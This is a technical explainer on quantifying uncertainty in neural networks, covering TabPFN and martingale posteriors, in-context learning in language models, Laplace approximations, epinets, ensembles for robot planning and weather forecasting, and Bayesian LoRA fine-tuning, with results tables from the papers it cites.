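The condition also does not guarantee the right amount of doubt. A network that ignored the tosses and always predicted 0.667 would satisfy it, but its martingale posterior would have no spread. The spread could also be too wide, because a network that reacted too strongly to each toss could still satisfy the condition.

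### Networks that read whole tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network for tables. Its developers trained it on millions of simulated datasets, generated by random systems of causes and effects and by random neural networks. The estate agency could give TabPFN a table of past sales and a description of a new house, and get a probability distribution for the house's price without further training.

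These distributions are often well calibrated. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to features computed by other pretrained networks and compared it with standard classifiers in 22,820 tests. TabPFN had the best average rank on both NLL and calibration error, though logistic regression was slightly more accurate.

But a price distribution combines noise with doubt about the average price. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) stress that the two cannot be separated from this output alone. The doubt can be large. Shi and colleagues used TabPFN to make 20 estimates of how a mutation changes a protein's stability, each from a random context of 100 measurements. Six estimates were positive and fourteen were negative. A model fitted to all 8,754 measurements gave a slightly negative value.

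Nagler and Rügamer use the network only once, because feeding simulated outcomes back into it may violate the martingale condition and takes a lot of computation. They then update its distribution with a simple formula. If $P_{k-1}(y)$ is the current probability of a price of at most $y$, and $y_k$ is a price drawn from that distribution, the update is

$$P_k(y) = (1 - \alpha_k)\, P_{k-1}(y) + \alpha_k\, H(y; y_k),$$

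where $H$ is a slightly smoothed step at $y_k$. Each draw moves a share $\alpha_k$ of the probability towards itself, and the construction guarantees a martingale.

The experiment tested 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of a price-like quantity among similar cases, using eight real datasets. The networks received 20% of each dataset, and the reference value came from a network of the same type that received the other 80%. The comparison method was the bootstrap, which reran the network on random resamples of the data. The table shows coverage averaged over the datasets. TabICL is a network similar to TabPFN.

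| | Martingale posterior | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 89% | 73% |
| TabICL | 85% | 58% |

The reference is an estimate, so comparing the intervals with it does not reveal errors that both networks share. The method is also limited because the shares $\alpha_k$ depend on the number of examples and features but not on the house. Two houses with the same predicted distribution therefore get the same interval, even if one is a common type with noisy prices and the other is unlike anything in the table.

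TabMGP, a method by Ng and colleagues, adds simulated rows to the table one at a time, taking the features from a randomly chosen earlier row and drawing the outcome from TabPFN. It usually adds 500 rows, then fits a linear or logistic regression to the enlarged table. The spread of the coefficients across many repetitions measures the doubt about them. TabPFN suits this method because its predictions do not depend on the order of the rows, though it still deviates from the martingale condition.

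The table gives the coverage of 95% credible sets in 30 setups, each repeated on 100 datasets. The Bayesian bootstrap simulates new rows by copying old ones.

| | Setups | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, simulated data | 7 | 99–100% | 46–66% |
| Linear regression, real data | 9 | 90–100% | 66–95% |
| Logistic regression, simulated data | 4 | 78–91% | 78–91% |
| Logistic regression, real data | 10 | 87–100% | 68–100% |

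TabMGP was clearly too confident on the simulated yes-or-no outcomes. Sets from a standard large-sample formula had at least 88% coverage in every setting, but they were usually larger than TabMGP's. TabMGP is also slow, taking about 70 seconds per sample for class labels and 200 for numerical outcomes.

Simulating futures does not reveal the network's bias on small tables. Shi and colleagues found that TabPFN's estimates, averaged over many contexts, were often too high or too low. Their method, TabCUQ, adds noise to the recorded outcomes, reruns the network and measures the spread of the estimates. It then widens the interval on both sides by the largest shift the noise caused. On seven real tasks with small contexts, this raised average coverage from 61–84% to 97–100%, for a target of 95%. The intervals were about twice as wide as ones that used the true bias and variance.

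### Comparison with Gaussian processes

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes, whose prior the developer chooses explicitly, using default settings for both. The table gives their interval scores on four test functions with little noise, in units of the outcomes' standard deviation. The interval score is the width of the 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside it, so lower is better.

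| Function | Training rows | Gaussian process | TabPFN 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| | 400 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Ackley, 10 inputs | 100 | 1.57 | 1.89 |
| | 400 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 100 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| | 160 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The Gaussian process often did better than TabPFN when data was scarce, and much better where its prior suited the function, as with Griewank. TabPFN did better on more complex functions with enough data. It also did better on the Buckling function with only 40 rows, where the Gaussian process's intervals were very narrow and most of its score came from misses, while TabPFN's wider intervals hardly ever missed.

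### Language models as learners from examples

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. It is not trained on simulated datasets with a known prior, so researchers have to test whether it updates like a Bayesian.

The evidence from single predictions is mixed. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a biased expectation about a coin but broadly follow Bayesian updates as they see more tosses. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open models up to 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation, and compared each prediction with $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, where $h$ and $t$ are the numbers of heads and tails so far. The predictions moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and those of larger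 models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models' results also changed when all the tosses appeared in a single prompt.

Falck and colleagues applied a stricter test by letting models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the data themselves. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed consistent with a martingale for 25 simulated tosses, but they deviated more often over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the simulated spread also shrank too slowly as the prompt gained examples. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' result, since a model can predict the next toss reasonably well and still be incoherent over a long sequence. Falck's and Samanta's groups tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these errors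 may be different in current models.

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) avoid long simulations by adding a few invented questions to the prompt, letting the model answer them, and then measuring the average entropy of its prediction for the real question. The invented answers can remove some of the doubt about the task but none of the noise, so the remaining entropy is an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty and the drop in entropy is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

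After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the ideal coin network's prediction has a total entropy of 0.637 nats, of which 0.040 is epistemic. The bound captures 0.003 nats of the epistemic part with one invented toss and 0.018 with ten. For more complex tasks, an optimiser searches for the questions that reveal the most epistemic uncertainty.

The bounds hold only if the model behaves like some Bayesian model. Jayasekera and colleagues encourage this by averaging predictions over shuffled orders of the examples and rejecting invented questions that change the average prediction too much. The estimates helped with choosing actions under uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar questions. These estimates describe the doubt implied by the model's own predictions, which can still be wrong.

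### Doubt about the training tasks

The fixed weights encode one distribution over tasks, and the network uses it as if it were the correct prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that a prior-data fitted network is calibrated only for tasks that its simulated data represent adequately. The network also does not represent doubt about the weights themselves, as Bayesian fine-tuning of language models tries to do.

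Suppose the coin comes from a mint that makes only two kinds, with a 20% and an 80% chance of heads, in equal numbers. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the 80% kind is 256 times as likely as the other, so the correct prediction is 0.798. The network trained on uniform biases still predicts 0.667, and its martingale posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13, although hardly any doubt should remain. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show that prompting cannot fully adapt such a network to a mixture of two coins, though changing its weights can. More tosses in the prompt concentrate the network's posterior around a single bias, and that posterior can never have two separate peaks.

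The windmill raises the same problem for tables. In training, the context and the queries come from the same source, so the network gets little practice with queries very unlike the context. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, warn that the network's accuracy on such queries can fall without any sign in its output. They propose checking each batch of new inputs by briefly retraining the network's final layers to contradict its original predictions on that batch while staying correct on some familiar labelled examples. If the retrained network can do both with little conflict, the new inputs probably differ from the familiar ones.

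On 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. These results somewhat overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the retraining speed using examples of known shifts. Their proof that the signal appears covers only extreme shifts. The proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, though they observed the mechanism behind the proof on nine. They also tested a version of TabPFN whose simulated training tables change over time. It made predictions worse on three datasets, and every shift that had been harmful remained harmful.

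## What is gained by restoring uncertainty over the weights?

Averaging over plausible weight settings makes a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It helps most when data are scarce or when a decision depends on several predictions at once. It helps much less in identifying which predictions on familiar inputs are wrong, and a larger or better calibrated single network often does that as well. Averaging also provides an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but in large networks this estimate is small and strongly correlated with aleatoric uncertainty.

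### A Gaussian around the trained weights

A deep ensemble multiplies the work of training, storage and prediction by the number of networks. The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. Let $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$ as before, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$. MAP training looks for the minimum of $U$, at $\hat w$. The slope there is zero, so close to $\hat w$ the function is roughly a bowl:

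$$U(w) \approx U(\hat w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat w)^\top H\, (w - \hat w).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat w$. Putting this expression into $e^{-U(w)}$ gives a Gaussian centred on $\hat w$ with covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. The data constrain the weights tightly in directions where $U$ curves sharply, and the Gaussian is wide in directions where $U$ curves little.

To get a prediction, the method treats the output as a linear function of the weights near $\hat w$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the spread of the weights gives the output a variance of $g^\top \Sigma g$, and

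$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, D] \approx \sigma^2 + g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

In the one-weight price model, $H$ is 5 after four sales and $g$ is $x$, so the formula gives $1 + 0.2x^2$, the exact answer.

Restoring uncertainty over the weights gives a windmill a larger predictive variance than a terraced house. Suppose the price depends on floor area and the number of sails, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight. The agency has 10,000 sales of terraced houses, all with an area of 1 or −1 and none with sails. The curvature is 10,001 for the area weight and 1 for the sails weight, which only the prior constrains, so their variances are about 0.0001 and 1. The predictive variance is about 1 for a terraced house and about 1 + 4² × 1 = 17 for a windmill with the same area and four sails. The plug-in prediction is identical for the two buildings because the trained weight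 for sails is zero.

For a real network, $H$ is too large to store, since a million weights give it a trillion entries. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues review the approximations in *Laplace Redux* (2021). The crudest keeps only the diagonal, which treats all weights as independent. KFAC treats only the layers as independent and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices together have two million entries instead of a trillion. In their tests, the diagonal version did significantly worse than KFAC.

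The width of the Gaussian also depends on the variance of the prior, which developers usually tune after training. They can tune it on held-out data or choose the value that makes the training data most probable. Laplace's method also estimates this probability.

### Leaving a delta on most of the weights

A cheaper option is to keep a Dirac delta on most of the weights and spread probability only over the rest. If $S$ is the chosen subset, the approximate posterior is

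$$\mathcal{N}(w_S;\, \hat w_S, \Sigma_S)\, \prod_{r \notin S} \delta(w_r - \hat w_r).$$

The subset can come from anywhere in the network. One proposal is to take the weights with the largest estimated variances. It uses a distance that remains finite to compare subsets, because the deltas rule out the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The most common choice is the last layer. The output is linear in those weights, so the linear prediction formula involves no further approximation. Here $g$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. Daxberger and colleagues found that a Gaussian on the last layer alone, added after training, usually predicted better than one on all the layers, which tended to underfit. They made it the default in their software library.

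A Gaussian on only the last layer saves computation, but it is as vulnerable to feature collapse as a density score. A Gaussian around one solution also leaves out other solutions far away in weight space, some of which an ensemble may reach from different random starts.

### A limit on confidence far from the data

ReLU classifiers with fixed weights become certain as an input moves away from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian on the last layer is enough to stop this for a yes-or-no question. Let $\phi$ be the features of an input, $\mu$ the mean of the last layer's weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The score then has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

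$$p \approx \mathrm{logistic}\left(\frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}\right).$$

A score of zero still gives 50%, so the predicted answer never changes and accuracy stays the same.

The proof follows from how the two parts of the fraction grow. Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator grows at that rate, and so does the square root in the denominator, so the ratio levels off. It cannot exceed

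$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights are best determined.

The limit on confidence can still be high. Take a classifier with score $wx$, where $w$ has mean 1 and variance 0.2. At $x = 10$ the plug-in probability is 99.995% and the averaged one is 97%. However far the input moves, the averaged probability stays below 97.3%. With a variance of 1, the limit is 83%. A wider prior lowers it further, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also makes the classifier underconfident on familiar inputs. Their proof covers two classes, and for more classes they rely on experiments. The proof holds for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it resembles the true posterior, so any spread in the weights gives some protection.

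### Costs and benefits on images

Daxberger and colleagues compared several methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images from other datasets as the unfamiliar ones. SWAG, one of these methods, fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in training. The third column shows how often a method gave an unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 50% is chance.

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Correct ranking | Computation, relative to one network |
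|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 92.1% | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% | 2 to 5 times |
| Variational Gaussian over all weights | 58.8% | 88.7% | 2 to 5 times |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% | almost 2 times in training, over 10 in prediction |
| Laplace, last layer | 69.0% | 92.2% | barely above 1 |
| Laplace, version chosen for robustness to shift | 55.7% | 92.4% | barely above 1 |

Laplace made the network much less confident on unfamiliar images but hardly improved the ranking, which only the ensemble clearly improved. The robust version's low confidence came with slightly worse calibration on ordinary test images.

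They also applied the last-layer method to existing networks and tested it on five realistic shifts in the data, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions and years. It was much better calibrated than the plain networks and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles.

Besides providing error bars, a posterior over the weights indicates which weights can change with little effect on the fit to old data. Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on ten versions of a digit recognition task in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. The plain network forgot the earlier versions, but a network that used the Laplace posterior from the old tasks as the prior for the next still had about 96% accuracy after all ten.

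### Epinets

An epinet, a design by Osband and colleagues, is a small extra network that gets the features of a trained network together with a random vector $z$. The prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z).$$

The weights stay fixed, and the variation comes from drawing a new $z$. If the output for an input hardly changes with $z$, the uncertainty is aleatoric, but if it changes a lot, more data could settle the answer. Suppose that $z$ could only be 1 or −1, and that the score for "rabbit" on an ambiguous drawing were $4.6z$. Then "rabbit" would get 99% when $z = 1$ and 1% when $z = -1$. Two labels drawn with the same $z$ would match 98% of the time, the same as for the pair of disagreeing classifiers described earlier.

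Training alone would not produce this variation, so part of the epinet is a random network that is never trained. It makes the output depend on $z$ from the start, and the trained part learns to cancel this variation where there are data. The random part acts as a prior, and Osband and colleagues consider its design and scale essential. They also stop the epinet's gradients from changing the main network.

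The main network runs only once for any number of draws of $z$. On ImageNet, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. The accuracy and NLL of single predictions barely changed, so the usual tests, which score one image at a time, do not show the gain. With inputs drawn at random, the difference might appear only in very large groups, so Osband and colleagues scored groups sampled to reveal it.

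### Robots that plan with five networks

Joint predictions matter in planning, where each predicted state is the starting point for the next. PETS, published by Chua and colleagues in 2018, became the standard early example. It trains five networks to predict how a simulated robot moves and uses their predictions to compare many sequences of actions. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. To evaluate a sequence, it simulates the robot's motion twenty times, each time using the predictions of one of the five networks.

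Chua and colleagues compared point and probabilistic outputs, each with one network and with five, on four tasks. The probabilistic networks output a mean and a variance. The table gives the overall ranking of the four combinations by final performance.

| | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Point output | 4th | 3rd |
| Mean and variance | 2nd | 1st |

Combining variance heads with an ensemble of networks ranked first on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. One network with a variance head ranked above five networks without one, so in these tasks the variance head contributed more than disagreement between networks. The main tests added no random noise to the robots' movements, so the variance heads were probably accounting for the networks' own errors, as they did for the noise-free molecular energies.

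On the half-cheetah, a running robot, PETS needed 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two algorithms that learn to act without a predictive model. Those figures combine the benefits of planning and uncertainty. The ranking in the table isolates the benefit of uncertainty and shows that five networks with variance heads perform better than one.

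### Weather forecasts

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN also combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, at a much larger scale. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train four networks separately to represent epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, each network draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step and uses them to adjust its normalisation layers, which amounts to slightly changing its weights. A full forecast has 56 versions of the next 15 days, 14 from each network.

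Random weights can therefore represent noise as well as doubt about the model, depending on how long each draw is kept. FGN uses one of its four networks for an entire 15-day forecast but redraws the 32 numbers at every step. This choice affects the variance of a total. The total price of the agency's ten houses at $x = 10$ has a variance of 2,010 if one unknown slope applies to all of them, but only 210 if the model redraws the slope for each house, because the errors then partly cancel.

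FGN's training loss is the continuous ranked probability score. For two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ of an outcome $y$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|.$$

The score is the average error of two forecasts minus half the gap between them, and lower is better. If the temperature is 14 degrees, two forecasts of 12 score 2, while forecasts of 12 and 17 score 0. Subtracting the gap rewards spread, and on average the score is best when the forecasts follow the true distribution. Alet and colleagues compute it separately for each place and variable. Each forecast is still consistent across the globe, because the same 32 random numbers affect every location.

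FGN clearly outperformed GenCast, the previous leading model, and predicted the paths of tropical cyclones significantly better. Each of its four networks took about 490 days of chip time to train. Each is also about three times as large as GenCast, so the comparison does not show how much the ensemble itself contributed.

In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) separate the sources more explicitly. Their model, Pangu-Bayes, draws eight settings of its weights from an approximate posterior and combines each with six perturbations of the state of the atmosphere, which gives 48 forecasts. They use the law of total variance to split the spread into a part due to the state and a part due to the weights. Either part can also serve as a forecast on its own, so they could test which was more useful for tropical cyclones.

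| Cyclones from 2023 with at least one forecast in which... | Number out of 88 |
|---|---|
| state perturbations alone predicted the path better than weight samples alone | 69 |
| weight samples alone predicted the intensity better than state perturbations alone | 58 |
| both were true of the same forecast | 37 |

The criterion is weak, because a cyclone with several forecasts can meet it by luck. In the forecasts that met both conditions, state perturbations reduced path errors by about 27%, while weight samples reduced intensity errors by only 2.5% on average. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because Hu and colleagues selected the forecasts for showing the pattern. Sampling the weights produced the wider spread at most lead times but the worse cyclone paths, so a larger epistemic term did not indicate a more useful one.

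Pangu-Bayes as a whole had 54% lower path errors than the average of its competitors. Its lower intensity errors came from a separate module for predicting intensity, so they are weak evidence for the value of sampling the weights.

### One larger network instead of several

An ensemble also uses more computation than a single network, so a fair comparison gives the single network more capacity. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a standard image network, with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. The two approaches also tended to help on the same images, as their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

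This is partly because, for any input and label, the members' average Brier score equals the Brier score of their average prediction plus the variance between members. Suppose the answer is "yes", and one member gives it 99% and another 1%. Summed over both classes, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 1.9602, which average 0.98. The averaged prediction of 50% scores 0.50, and the variance is 0.48. The variance on an image is therefore how much averaging the predictions improves on the members' average score. Abe and colleagues found that a larger network helps on much the same images.

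They then tested whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar data independently of the individual members' uncertainty. Both rose, but among images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Under exact Bayesian inference in the one-weight model, by contrast, the noise is the same at $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, but the variance from the weight is a hundred times larger at $x = 10$. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from the posterior, and they advise against relying on disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

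The finding also holds for accuracy on shifted images. Across well over a hundred single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, performance on ordinary test images largely predicted performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined networks with different architectures.

Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network that matches an ensemble is not always straightforward. Their experiments provide little evidence about new classes, such as windmills, because the unfamiliar images showed the same classes as the training images. The experiments also scored predictions one at a time rather than jointly. A single network with fixed weights, however wide, treats its errors on ten houses as independent, and the epinet results suggest that uncertainty over the weights helps most with joint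 predictions.

### Two terms that move together

In the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods were about as good as a plain network at identifying wrong predictions. They also tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms measure different things. The rank correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that provide both.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, so the rest comes from the methods and formulas.

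One test of epistemic uncertainty mixed ordinary images with corrupted ones and checked which scores could separate the two. A method's theoretically motivated epistemic term was often not its best score. The strongest method that outputs a distribution was an ensemble whose members share most of their layers, but it fell to the level of the plain network when it was scored by its mutual information.

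Two scores from different sources were much less correlated. The Mahalanobis distance to the training data and the entropy of a plain softmax had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no relation to disagreement among human annotators, as one would want from an epistemic score. But it had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its lead disappeared at the next strength up. DDU, which also uses density but without that tuning, was the worst of all at detecting corrupted images, ranking only 67.5% of pairs correctly. The low correlation shows that a single network can supply two distinct signals, but not whether the distance score recognises other kinds of unfamiliar input.

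### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Larger networks tend to disagree less with each other, even when the data are too limited to settle the prediction. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* explains how averaging can cause this. Suppose a trained network is equally likely to give a windmill a 99% or a 1% chance of selling, depending on its random initialization. The variance between networks is 0.24. If each forecaster instead averages four such networks, the variance between forecasters falls to 0.06, and with 64 networks each it falls to 0.004. All the forecasters now predict about 50%. Under the formulas, that uncertainty would count as aleatoric, although nearly all of it comes from having too little data on windmill sales.

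The paper's hypothesis is that a wide network averages internally in a similar way. In its experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy stayed level as networks grew wider, while mutual information fell. Splitting large networks into smaller ones recovered some of the disagreement, including in modern image networks. According to the paper, these results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible.

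The effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs is mixed. When 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were grouped into larger and larger averages, the groups' disagreement became slowly worse at picking out photographs of house numbers. For the wider digit networks, it became slightly better at picking out pictures of clothing. Detection depends on how a score ranks inputs, so it can still work well when the score shrinks for every input.

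Christensen and colleagues give a further reason why the epistemic term, the mutual information, shrinks. Their constraint on confident ensembles applies only when the average entropy of the $N$ members is below $\log 2 / N$, which is 0.14 nats for five members and 0.07 for ten, and it affects more inputs as networks grow. They trained networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. As size increased, both the average entropy and the mutual information fell, while accuracy and the detection of unseen classes improved. The average entropy often detected those classes better than the mutual information did. A threshold for the epistemic term that works for a small network will therefore not work for a larger one, and a low value in a large network is weak evidence that the data determine the prediction.

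### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Language models are far too large for a posterior over all their weights, but developers often adapt them by training very few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product of two narrow matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bayesian versions put a distribution on $A$, $B$ or both, and give every other weight a single fixed value.

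They differ mainly in how they find the width of that distribution:

- Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter, as described above.
- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$ during fine-tuning.
- ScalaBL places $r$ random numbers between $B$ and $A$, where $r$ is the rank, and learns only their means and variances.
- Training-free Bayesianization, or TFB, adds noise of a single size to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest size that keeps accuracy within a chosen tolerance.

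*BaRA* (2026) notes that early approaches added substantial computation, for example by training several adapters. Newer ones need less. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary LoRA is the limit of its method as the posterior shrinks to a point. The method took about 1.2 times as long to train and lowered the ECE by up to 84%.

These gains look smaller when the baseline is calibrated. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the question sets used in earlier papers, a single temperature fitted on held-out data was about as good as BLoB or TFB. Fine-tuning adds little on these sets. On one, a test of school science, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods were mostly calibrating predictions the model could already make before fine-tuning.

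Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's predicted probabilities while improving its accuracy. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, while the NLL of the ordinary adapter worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. Uncertainty over the adapter helped here, but only when the training set was small. With more examples, all the methods gave similar results, as expected if the posterior narrows.

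Samplawski and colleagues also added noise to radiology images in a set of medical questions. Accuracy fell for every method, but the ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace became more uncertain. Temperature scaling was competitive here too.

Most of the Bayesian methods averaged ten samples, so they ran the whole model ten times for each prediction. Laplace avoided this but needed far more memory than the others, and its results varied between datasets.

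The clearest advantage came in active learning. The model had to choose which of four equations matched a plotted curve. It started with ten labelled examples, and after each round of training it got labels for the ten it scored as most informative. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than the single adapters, and ScalaBL, which Samplawski's group had developed, did especially well. The Bayesian methods picked examples by BALD and the single adapters by total entropy. Averaging predictions may also have improved NLL even with the same labelled examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from choosing better ones.
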